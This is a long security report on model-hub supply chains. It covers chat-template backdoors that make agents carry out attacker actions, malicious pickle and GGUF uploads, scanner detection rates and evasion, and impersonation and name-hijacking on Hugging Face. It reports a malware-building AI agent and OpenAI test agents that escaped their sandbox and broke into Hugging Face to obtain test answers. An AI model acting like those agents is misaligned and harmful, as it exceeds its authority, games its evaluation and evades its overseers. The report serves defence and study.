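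Three of the models gave similar results on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, the four programs the researchers tried. This is expected, because each program applies the template before the model runs. The similarity matters mainly because Pillar's earlier post suggested that models with simple templates were at lower risk, since programs like these often use a built-in template instead of the one in the file.

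The results for agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, the altered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's action in 60.9% of triggered runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9% and Qwen3-8B in 19.2%. Without the trigger, no model did so in more than 0.8% of runs. On a second benchmark, the rate was 83.0% for Mistral-8B and 33.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, which took the attacker's action in 17.2% of runs even with the original template.

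Fogel and colleagues say that Qwen's low attack success rate on AgentDojo came from its long reasoning before acting and shouldn't count as a safety feature. In some failed attacks, Qwen ran out of space before it finished reasoning, which supports their explanation. In others, it focused on the user's request, which looks more like a small amount of real resistance. Whenever the attack succeeded, Qwen's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so a person reading it could have caught the problem.

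Defences against prompt injection hardly helped. They typically mark emails, web pages and tool results so that the model won't follow instructions in them, but the hidden line arrives with the model's legitimate instructions. One defence that warned the model about injected instructions lowered Mistral's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

The researchers also ran two complete demonstrations with unmodified agent software. A shopping agent sent a made-up customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase as normal. A coding agent added a link to an outside script to a web application in all five triggered runs and didn't mention it when summarising its work. These are small numbers from prepared scenarios, but they show that a checkout page or a developer's routine request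 can trigger the attack, so the attacker doesn't always have to supply the trigger. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate paper on the same kind of attack, reports experiments on six open-source and three closed models.

### What happened after the disclosure

Pillar Security told Hugging Face about template backdoors in June 2025 and pointed out that the hub's web page displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. A user could read that template, find nothing wrong and then download another file with a different template. Hugging Face replied a week later that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio answered that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models. When Fogel and colleagues published their study in 2026, neither company had committed to a fix, and Hugging Face's security scans had not flagged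 the altered models that the researchers uploaded as a test.

Until November 2026, the attack existed only in research, which made the companies' position easier to defend. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* similarly argues that Pillar's post revealed how little people could see of the instructions their models were receiving, but did not demonstrate widespread abuse.

### Malicious uploads in 2025 and 2026

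The first of three recent cases used the pickle format. On 20 January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models to Hugging Face. Loading their files would have connected the user's computer to a fixed address and given control of the computer to whoever operated that address. Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged them. Hugging Face removed both within a day and improved the scanner, and ReversingLabs (2025) announced the find on 6 February. The two models look like a trial run, because they didn't imitate any popular model and PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them.

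In the second case, a new Hugging Face account uploaded a supposed fine-tune of Llama 3.2 on 24 November 2026. The files contained a program for stealing credentials and no real weights. Later that day, the software company JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a report on the account. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the report, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the program could run in three ways: through custom Python files, pickle files, or a chat template that tried to break out of its restricted engine.

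Up-to-date software would have stopped two of the three. Recent versions of PyTorch block such pickle files by default, and Transformers runs templates in a sandbox (a closed-off environment). Some model servers run templates without one. The custom code would still have run for any user who allowed it.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was a hacking tool called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Criminals had already used ARTEX to steal credentials and signing certificates, according to research by the security company Check Point covered in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026). JFrog had unusually direct evidence because the agent ran the malicious program on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. As designed, the program posted the agent's OpenAI key, database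 password and list of tasks to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that had no weights and triggered no warning from the hub. It searched for folders and settings that suggest a particular model-hosting service, so the intended victim may have been a server that loads models automatically rather than a person looking for a chatbot. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data except the agent's own, and the person directing the agent remains unidentified.

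The third case came to light two days later, on 26 November, when Düzgün, who publishes on the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the following day, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Their uploaders advertised all five as versions with the refusals removed, which people expect to get from unofficial sources.

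Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. The program can steal saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract the program from the model file and launch it. Loading the model didn't start the program, so the attack depended on somebody trusting the chatbot enough to run the command.

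Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and changed the templates only on 26 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case. People who downloaded the models before the change have the hidden program on their computers but not the instruction that leads to it.

The other three models contained no hidden program, but their templates added a false system instruction whenever a very common phrase appeared in the user's message. The instruction told an agent to download a script and run it. Fogel and colleagues had tested this kind of backdoor, and here an actual attacker used it. It would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody has established what the script did, because Düzgün couldn't obtain a copy.

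The evidence doesn't support the claim of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's post. Düzgün acknowledges that one person can download a model several times. Many people who downloaded one may never have run the command or connected the model to an agent, and KIberblick notes that the number of infected computers is unknown. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one remained available elsewhere, a problem that a later section covers.

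Five models is very few for a hub of that size, about one in 36,000 even when compared with the roughly 180,000 repositories that held GGUF files in April. The count is more reliable for attached programs than for templates. The point where a model's data should end can be calculated exactly, but deciding whether a template is malicious requires judgement, and a scan can miss a disguised one. The count also describes a single day. If Düzgün had scanned on 25 November, Mir2k's templates would have been clean and only the extra bytes would have exposed the models.

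The scan's main limitation is that it looked for poisoned templates and appended bytes, not for backdoors in the weights. If a volunteer had unknowingly converted one of the models that Egashira and colleagues designed to turn harmful when quantized, the resulting GGUF file would have an ordinary template and no bytes after its last tensor. Its repository would be counted among the millions in which the scan found nothing.

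## What file scanners and restricted loaders can stop

A file scanner searches a model file for dangerous code before anyone loads it. A restricted loader opens the file but calls only functions on an approved list. Both deal mainly with pickle files, because these can call Python functions while they load. Some scanners also cover other formats.

### How a scanner checks a file

The scanner first unpacks the file to find the pickle, which PyTorch, for example, normally stores inside a ZIP archive. It then reads the pickle's instructions without running them and lists the functions they would import.

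Next, the scanner compares those names with a list. Suppose a file imports one function that rebuilds a grid of weights, another that creates a dictionary, and a third that runs a system command. The first two are routine, but a model has no obvious need for the third, so the scanner flags the file. An antivirus engine separately compares the file's contents with the signatures of known malware. The model hub then shows users a label based on the results.

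### What Hugging Face runs and what users see

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone changes it, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It uses the antivirus engine ClamAV and an import scan based on the open-source tool PickleScan. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has added detection for common pickle-based model files, so the warning on Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks is out of date.

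The hub also shows scan results from outside companies. Guardian, a commercial scanner from Protect AI, looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI). Code in a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner checks any code it finds for signs of malicious use (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog). VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines, joined them in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

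Hugging Face shows a badge beside each file and, for pickle files, a list of imports with the suspicious ones highlighted. If any file is marked unsafe, a warning appears on the repository. A missing badge can mean that the scan is pending or has failed. Hugging Face describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort and leaves the final decision to the user.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), which tested the hub's scanners, reports that the hub displays the most severe label when they disagree. This rule makes warnings less likely to get lost, but one scanner's mistake is enough to mark a harmless file as unsafe. In the tests, harmless Keras models that contained custom code received an "Unsafe" label. Two malicious test files were labelled "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported their format.

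Qin and colleagues collected the hub's pickle-scan results for the 9,544 pickle files in their survey of recent, popular repositories. The hub had labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and the 685 without a valid result by hand and found nothing malicious. Most of the "unsafe" files were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. With nearly a third of all files marked "caution", users probably learn to ignore that label.

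### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, relies mainly on a list of forbidden functions. The security company Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that such a list is always incomplete, because its maintainers would have to identify every dangerous function in practically every Python library. Libraries also keep changing, and the scanner misses a newly dangerous function until someone adds it to the list.

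Even a complete list would not reliably separate safe files from malicious ones, because many functions have both legitimate and harmful uses. The YOLO files that Hugging Face marked unsafe rebuild the model using getattr, a standard Python function that looks up a named part of an object, but an attacker could use it too. Allowing getattr would prevent these false alarms but also remove a useful warning.

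Researchers have evaded several scanners, and developers have patched some of the gaps, as Hugging Face did after ReversingLabs' report in 2025.

A scanner or loader that uses a list of permitted functions blocks or flags anything that isn't on the list, so its maintainers don't have to know about a dangerous function in advance. However, it can also block or flag legitimate models that use something unusual. PickleScan combines a list of permitted functions with a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted functions. To build a list for machine learning, Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories and kept the imports it judged harmless. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

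### Restricting what a file can do as it loads

A restricted loader checks the functions a file references against a permitted list as it opens the file. If a function isn't on the list, loading stops before that function can run. The user doesn't need to interpret a warning, but may be left with a model that won't load.

The most widely available restricted loader is PyTorch's weights-only loading, the default since PyTorch 2.6. It allows only a small set of functions for rebuilding weights and related data. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered their models only as pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside the default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

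Users can add to PyTorch's list of allowed functions, but they have to judge which ones are safe. Some libraries turn the protection off instead. Flair, a text-processing library, does this because its models won't load otherwise, so a user who relies on PyTorch's default may not be protected.

PickleBall is designed to build a better list for each library. It reads the library's source code to identify the functions a particular class of model needs to load, then applies that list to the downloaded file. If the file imports an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only when the model tries to use it. This lets a model load when, for example, the unlisted function belongs to leftover training records. Building a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

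In tests on 252 clean models, weights-only loading accepted 157 and PickleBall accepted 201. Both blocked all 84 malicious models. Weights-only loading rejected every clean model from four of the 16 libraries and accepted every one from the other 12. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved YOLO models, mostly because their files referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. How often a restricted loader rejects clean models therefore depends heavily on what someone uses it for. Either loader would frustrate someone working with YOLO, while someone using a common text-embedding library might never notice the restrictions.

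Restricted loaders can also have flaws. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with weights-only loading turned on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). Version 2.6 fixed that flaw and made weights-only loading the default. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10. Weights-only loading is still much safer than ordinary pickle loading if the software is up to date.

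*PickleBall* also leaves open whether an attacker could misuse the functions that a restricted loader permits, although its authors knew of no such attack.

The strictest option is to refuse pickle altogether. This blocks every pickle attack, but it also blocks models that exist only as pickle, which made up 21% of popular repositories in March 2025. Language models are usually less affected, because the major developers now publish in safetensors. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes include an extra pickle file that records the training settings, but people don't normally need it to run the model.

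### Measured detection and false alarms

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, an early large-scale scanner that ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. MalHug extracts code from model files and follows how data moves through it, so it can look for harmful behaviour as well as suspicious names. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, though that count doesn't include any it missed.

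To measure a detection rate, researchers need files they already know to be malicious or clean. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares several tools on PickleBall's collection of 84 malicious and 252 clean models. The table adds the weights-only result from the PickleBall study, which used the same collection.

| Tool | Malicious models caught or blocked, of 84 | Clean models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
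|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

ModelScan and PickleScan each flagged 6.3% of clean models. ModelAudit caught a few more malicious models but flagged 36% of the clean ones. DynaHug, which looks for unusual activity as a model loads, flagged every model because its detector was trained only on the normal activity of text-generation models.

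ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, loads and runs each model on an isolated machine, records its requests to the operating system, and looks for harmful sequences such as reading a password file and then sending data to another computer. This explains both its zero false alarms and its low detection rate. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Others needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, and one had been mislabelled as malicious. A hub might still want to remove a model that prints "hacked" when it loads, but missing it is less serious than missing a model that steals passwords.

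Qin and colleagues tested their scanner, DITTO, on a larger collection of 92 malicious and 959 clean models. DITTO works through a pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then keeps only the steps that matter for security. In one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two. A language model then judges whether the remaining steps look like ordinary model loading. The figures below are percentages.

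| Scanner | Files scanned successfully | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| PickleScan | 98.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Fickling | 98.9 | 1.2 | 99.5 |
| DITTO | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't process, which makes the older tools look better than they are. None of the three could scan one group of seven malicious files, so PickleScan caught 85 of all 92 malicious files. *Beyond F1* (2026) therefore evaluates scanners on how many files they can handle and how often they finish, as well as on accuracy.

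DITTO did best in this comparison, but its developers also assembled the collection, partly from files they had gathered while studying weaknesses in other scanners. Its results also varied with the language model it used. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, DITTO missed nothing and wrongly flagged about seven clean files per run. In seven of the 20 false alarms that the researchers examined from these runs, the model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, which the researchers describe as obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

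Two studies got very different results from Fickling, although both used nearly all of PickleBall's malicious files. It missed 82 of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's study but only 1.2% in Qin and colleagues'. Ali and Case attribute its poor detection to crashes and archives it couldn't read, so the version they used or the way they ran it may explain the difference. Both studies also contradict Trail of Bits' finding that 99% of safe files pass. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few basic Python types, which suggests that they didn't use the broader machine-learning list.

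There is less public evidence that commercial scanners work. JFrog said in March 2025 that its scanner eliminated 96% of the false positives on Hugging Face. In the tests of harmless Keras models later that year, JFrog's scanner marked them "Unsafe", a more severe label than Protect AI's. The 96% figure covers many more files, so these tests don't disprove it, but they show that JFrog's scanner couldn't always tell harmless code from malicious code.

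### Why most alarms are false

As with the backdoor detectors described earlier, most of a file scanner's alarms are false when malicious files are rare. Let N be the number of repositories, m the number that are malicious, d the share of malicious ones that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is

d · m / (d · m + f · (N − m))

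Suppose 226,310 repositories include five malicious ones, the number Düzgün found in November 2026. A scanner with a hypothetical 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,263 clean repositories and correctly flag at most five malicious ones, so only about one alarm in 450 would be genuine. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would still be nearly 1,600 false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean repository in 45,000.

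Ali and Case ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 models and counted a model as flagged if any of the four raised an alarm. Manual inspection confirmed only eight of the 565 flagged models (1.4%) as malicious. Hugging Face combines scanners in much the same way, by displaying the most severe label.

A slower second check can help with the workload. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is practical for a few hundred alarms. But it detected only five of the eight malicious models. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing else. If the hub had relied on ModelShield alone to dismiss alarms, it would have dismissed those three.

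Ali and Case also scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones. The researchers describe two of these as real-world malware. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The other scanners tested detected between 29% (ModelScan) and 93% (ModelAudit) of the 41 models. ModelShield scores 100% on this set because its detections defined the set.

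A useful scanner for GGUF files has to check different things. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, looks for suspicious chat templates and for data hidden outside the model's weights. It can also rebuild the file to remove the hidden data without changing the weights. This avoids some of the false-alarm problem, because removing data that no model needs is easier than deciding whether it is malicious.

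### What a clean result means

A clean result means the scanners found no known dangerous code in the parts of the file they could read. These scanners don't test how the model behaves, so a file with a backdoor in its weights can pass every scan and load normally in a restricted loader. *PickleBall* explicitly excludes tampered weights from the attacks it is designed to stop.

Monitoring the model as it runs doesn't close this gap either. ModelShield checks for harmful requests to the operating system, but a model trained to write insecure code makes the same requests as one that writes safe code. Telling the two apart requires behavioural tests or the weight detectors described earlier.

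## How trust works on model-hosting hubs

A scan label is only one of the things a person sees before downloading a model. Someone looking for a smaller copy of Qwen3.6-27B finds many repositories with similar names and has little information about each one beyond what the hub displays.

| What the user sees | Who supplies it | What anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Whoever registered it | That the name was free; the hub also verifies some organisations |
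| Download count | The hub's counter | Nothing that ties a download to a separate person |
| Likes | Other accounts | Little that ties an account to a real person |
| Model card | The uploader | Normally nothing |
| Declared base model | The uploader | Normally nothing |
| Scan label | The hub and outside security companies | Known dangerous code, in files the scanners can read |

In May 2026, an attacker faked several of these signals at once. The attacker's repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had a model card almost identical to that of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, and it included a program that downloads password-stealing malware. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the fake reached the hub's list of top trending repositories with more than 200,000 downloads. According to an earlier version of the report, those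 downloads came within a day and were probably inflated. HiddenLayer also found that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository seemed to be automatically generated, according to the news site Claw Times.

The scan label is also less informative for large models because Hugging Face's documentation limits its virus scan to files smaller than 2 GB, as KIberblick points out. A four-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B is about seven times that size. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports totals from Düzgün's November scan that work out to an average of about 11 GB per GGUF repository on the hub.

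### Who a model's relatives are

The declared base model matters because users rely on it to know which developer's work they are getting. The uploader normally enters it in the model card's settings, and the hub then lists the upload among the models derived from that base. A stranger can therefore get a model listed as a Qwen derivative by entering the name of a Qwen model.

The family trees that Laufer and colleagues reconstructed depend on these entries. A third of the models in their dataset had no model card, so the parent is probably missing for many of them. Counts of descendants therefore probably leave out some models, and they may include others whose uploaders named the wrong parent. Because uploaders write the entries themselves, finding out how often that happens would require comparing the models' weights, which the next section covers.

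Even so, the records show how heavily the hub depends on a few original releases. The 170,000 declared variants of Qwen make up about one in 18 public models. A flaw in a widely used Qwen release could spread to many models that other people built from it, although fine-tuning and merging would weaken some kinds of flaw.

People outside the original development teams do most of the conversion work. Qwen published about one in 530 of the GGUF conversions of its models. Seven accounts supplied all the files in oobabooga's quality test. A few such accounts become known for files that load properly and lose little quality, and users return to them.

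### How an honest volunteer passes on a harmful model

Suppose an unknown account publishes a fine-tune of Qwen that writes unusually good code. A volunteer with a long record of reliable conversions downloads it, runs the standard software and uploads nine GGUF versions. If the fine-tune's creator used the method Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, all nine could write insecure code, even though the full-precision model does not.

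The volunteer did nothing wrong and may have tested the files carefully for loss of quality. But many people who would have hesitated to download a model from the unknown account will trust the volunteer's copy. The volunteer's reputation is good evidence that the conversion was competent but much weaker evidence about the source model, because the volunteer probably knows no more about its training than anyone else.

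A poisoned chat template can spread in the same way. The volunteer is more likely to notice it, because a template is readable text, but if they miss it, they publish the hidden instructions from an account that users trust.

Merging makes responsibility even harder to assign. Someone who combines several fine-tunes may activate a backdoor that nobody could have triggered in any of them alone, and the merged model carries that person's name. A user who discovers the backdoor would naturally suspect the publisher of the merge first, rather than whoever made one of the fine-tunes.

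### Old names, future names and borrowed names

On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name. Programs often fetch models by that address without anyone looking at the page. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 how an attacker could take over an address its owner had abandoned.

When an owner deletes an account, the account name can become available again. Someone else can then register it, create a model with the old name and publish different files at the same address. Any program that still uses the address downloads the replacement. If the original owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old one, the hub redirects requests to the new location, so the old address still seems to work. The redirect stops once an attacker recreates the model at the old address.

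Unit 42 used this method to run its own code in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues included models from accounts that no longer existed. The demonstration showed that a large company's catalogue can inherit the hub's naming problem. A program that requests one exact version of a model is safer, because a newly created repository wouldn't contain that version.

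Attackers can also claim names before the real models exist. The Mir2k account, which published two of the malicious GGUF models found in November 2026, had created twelve empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, according to KIberblick. If Qwen's developer had then released a model of that name, people searching for a GGUF copy could have found Mir2k's page.

An account that impersonates a company can expose the company's own private models. A researcher registered an unverified organisation account that appeared to belong to a company. Employees assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change everything they uploaded.

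### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported a much larger case of impersonation, with 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, on the Russian site SecurityLab. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency.

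The most popular fake contained no model. If a user allowed the repository's custom code to run, that code installed a mining program before any weights could load. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners did not detect this because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did.

This fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warns that this isn't a count of infected servers. Automated software tests often download small models repeatedly, which may account for part of the total. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or less than 20 cents per download of this fake. The attacker may have had other wallets, but the sum suggests that relatively few downloads led to long periods of mining. In one case,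 nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster began mining together and stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened.

The remote-access malware that Ali and Case found had appeared in March, also disguised as a Qwen2 model. Its repository held a 10.2 KB file and no real weights, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Even a very small language model normally takes up many megabytes, so a person who glanced at the file list would have had reason to doubt it, but an automated server wouldn't necessarily check the file size.

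### When the hub itself is compromised

All of these attackers used the hub much as an ordinary member would. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

The agents came from an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, both of which OpenAI had made less likely to refuse such work. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models had escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages. The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions and tried to get them.

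The agents entered Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the agents used it to collect credentials and move into several internal clusters. They were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

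Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with any public model. It also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) and found them clean. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the company reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. The company identified no effect on any other customer's models or datasets.

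The intrusion extended beyond the five datasets. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached an internal database and some source-code repositories, obtained write permissions, and opened a store of secrets that held 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys. The company found no unauthorised change to the software it distributes, but the agents may have had the chance to make one.

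The agents were looking for test answers, and replacing models would not have helped them. But someone who gained write access to hosted files could put a different model behind a well-known name and leave its model card, download count and likes unchanged. A user who checked all three would not detect the replacement.

### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, so control of the hub may soon change. In his announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform, and promised that it would stay open to models from every developer.

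Nvidia has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face but still expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Reuters attributed its account of the questions to two unnamed people. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

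Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) tracks four promises about the platform, three of which Nvidia included in a regulatory filing. One is that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. The fourth, that users won't need Nvidia's hardware, is based on statements by Huang, who was chief executive until 11 November.

People choosing a model rely on whoever decides what the hub scans, verifies and promotes. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would make those decisions about its own models as well as its competitors'. Huang also promises better safety and model evaluation, and Nvidia has far more money to spend on both. The purchase could therefore improve the hub's checks while giving one company more influence over them.

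### What happens after someone reports a model

Outside researchers, not the hub's scanners, found the malicious uploads described here. Hugging Face often acts within a day of a report, as it did in the ReversingLabs and JFrog cases.

Discovery usually takes longer than removal. Mir2k's first malicious file had been online for about four days when Düzgün's scan found it. The five repositories were still online when Düzgün published his findings the next day, but Faisal described them as disabled on 28 November. Faster removal would help, but most of the exposure in this case came before discovery.

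Removing accounts doesn't necessarily stop the person behind them. Pluto discovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but within days the attacker published 19 more repositories. When Antipov reported the case on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy from another account was still available.

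Copies on other platforms can survive too. On 29 November, KIberblick found that one of the five malicious GGUF files was still available from Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, exactly matched the one Düzgün had published. Hugging Face could not delete that copy because another company hosted it.

A takedown also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. These may remain on a laptop, in a server's cache or in a company's internal model store, perhaps under a new name. KIberblick advises searching for them by hash and quarantining any match, without deleting it, until someone has decided whether it is needed as evidence. Similarly, if volunteers had converted a backdoored fine-tune to GGUF, disabling the original would leave all their files in place, and each would need a separate decision.

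### Stricter vetting or an open hub

One response is to check models before the public can download them. The case for this is strong when a repository exists only to do harm, since a fake model with no weights has no legitimate users. Critics also want the hub to apply its rules to real models that help people do harm. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety restrictions removed. The hub had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

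Removing a model's refusals and hiding a backdoor in it are different problems, although they overlap. A model without refusals is usually what its uploader claims, and its users want it that way. But it can also serve as bait, as the five malicious GGUF models did. KIberblick notes that such a model isn't automatically malicious, but that anyone using it has to trust the person who altered it.

Checking every upload by hand would take a large staff. The 105,000 uploads that Ali and Case scanned in spring 2026 spanned 42 days, an average of about 2,500 a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the hub would need about 52 people working eight-hour days with no breaks. They would also have to examine later changes, such as Mir2k's switch to malicious templates. Ten minutes would also be far too little time to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

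Allowing only verified organisations to publish would take much less work, but it would remove most of what people use the hub for, including the volunteers' GGUF conversions. Without those, people with ordinary laptops would have to convert the models themselves, wait for the developer to do it, or use a less closely watched site. Independent researchers also benefit from openness. Düzgün could scan every public repository because anyone can access them.

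After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in OpenAI's statement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face had a practical reason for this view. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

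That is good evidence for the value of open-weight models, but weaker evidence for letting unknown accounts publish without review. GLM-5.2 came from an established developer and would presumably have passed a stricter check. A hub could let anyone upload but be more selective about what it promotes, for instance by keeping new accounts off the trending list until someone has examined their files. Mir2k and the account in JFrog's case were both new. An attacker could respond by first building a record of harmless models, or by publishing a doctored fine-tune and waiting for a trusted volunteer to convert it.

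## What signing and provenance records can prove

A digital signature can reveal that someone has swapped a model's files on a hub, because it ties the exact contents of the files to whoever signed them. A provenance record lists what the files were made from, which tools produced them and who ran each step. Both provide evidence about a model's history but don't test how it behaves.

### How signing works

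Signing starts with a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A common method, SHA-256, always produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a whole model. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group. The publisher's software lists every file, such as the weights, settings and tokenizer, and calculates a hash H for each. It then signs the list, or manifest, with a private key that only the publisher holds:

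hᵢ = H(fileᵢ)

manifest = (name₁, h₁), …, (nameₙ, hₙ)

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The manifest and signature go into a small separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. After a download, the user's software hashes every file again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker who replaces a model can sign the replacement with their own key, and that signature will be valid.

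A thief who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a signing system that OpenSSF supports, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. It also records the signing in a public log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. The publisher can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

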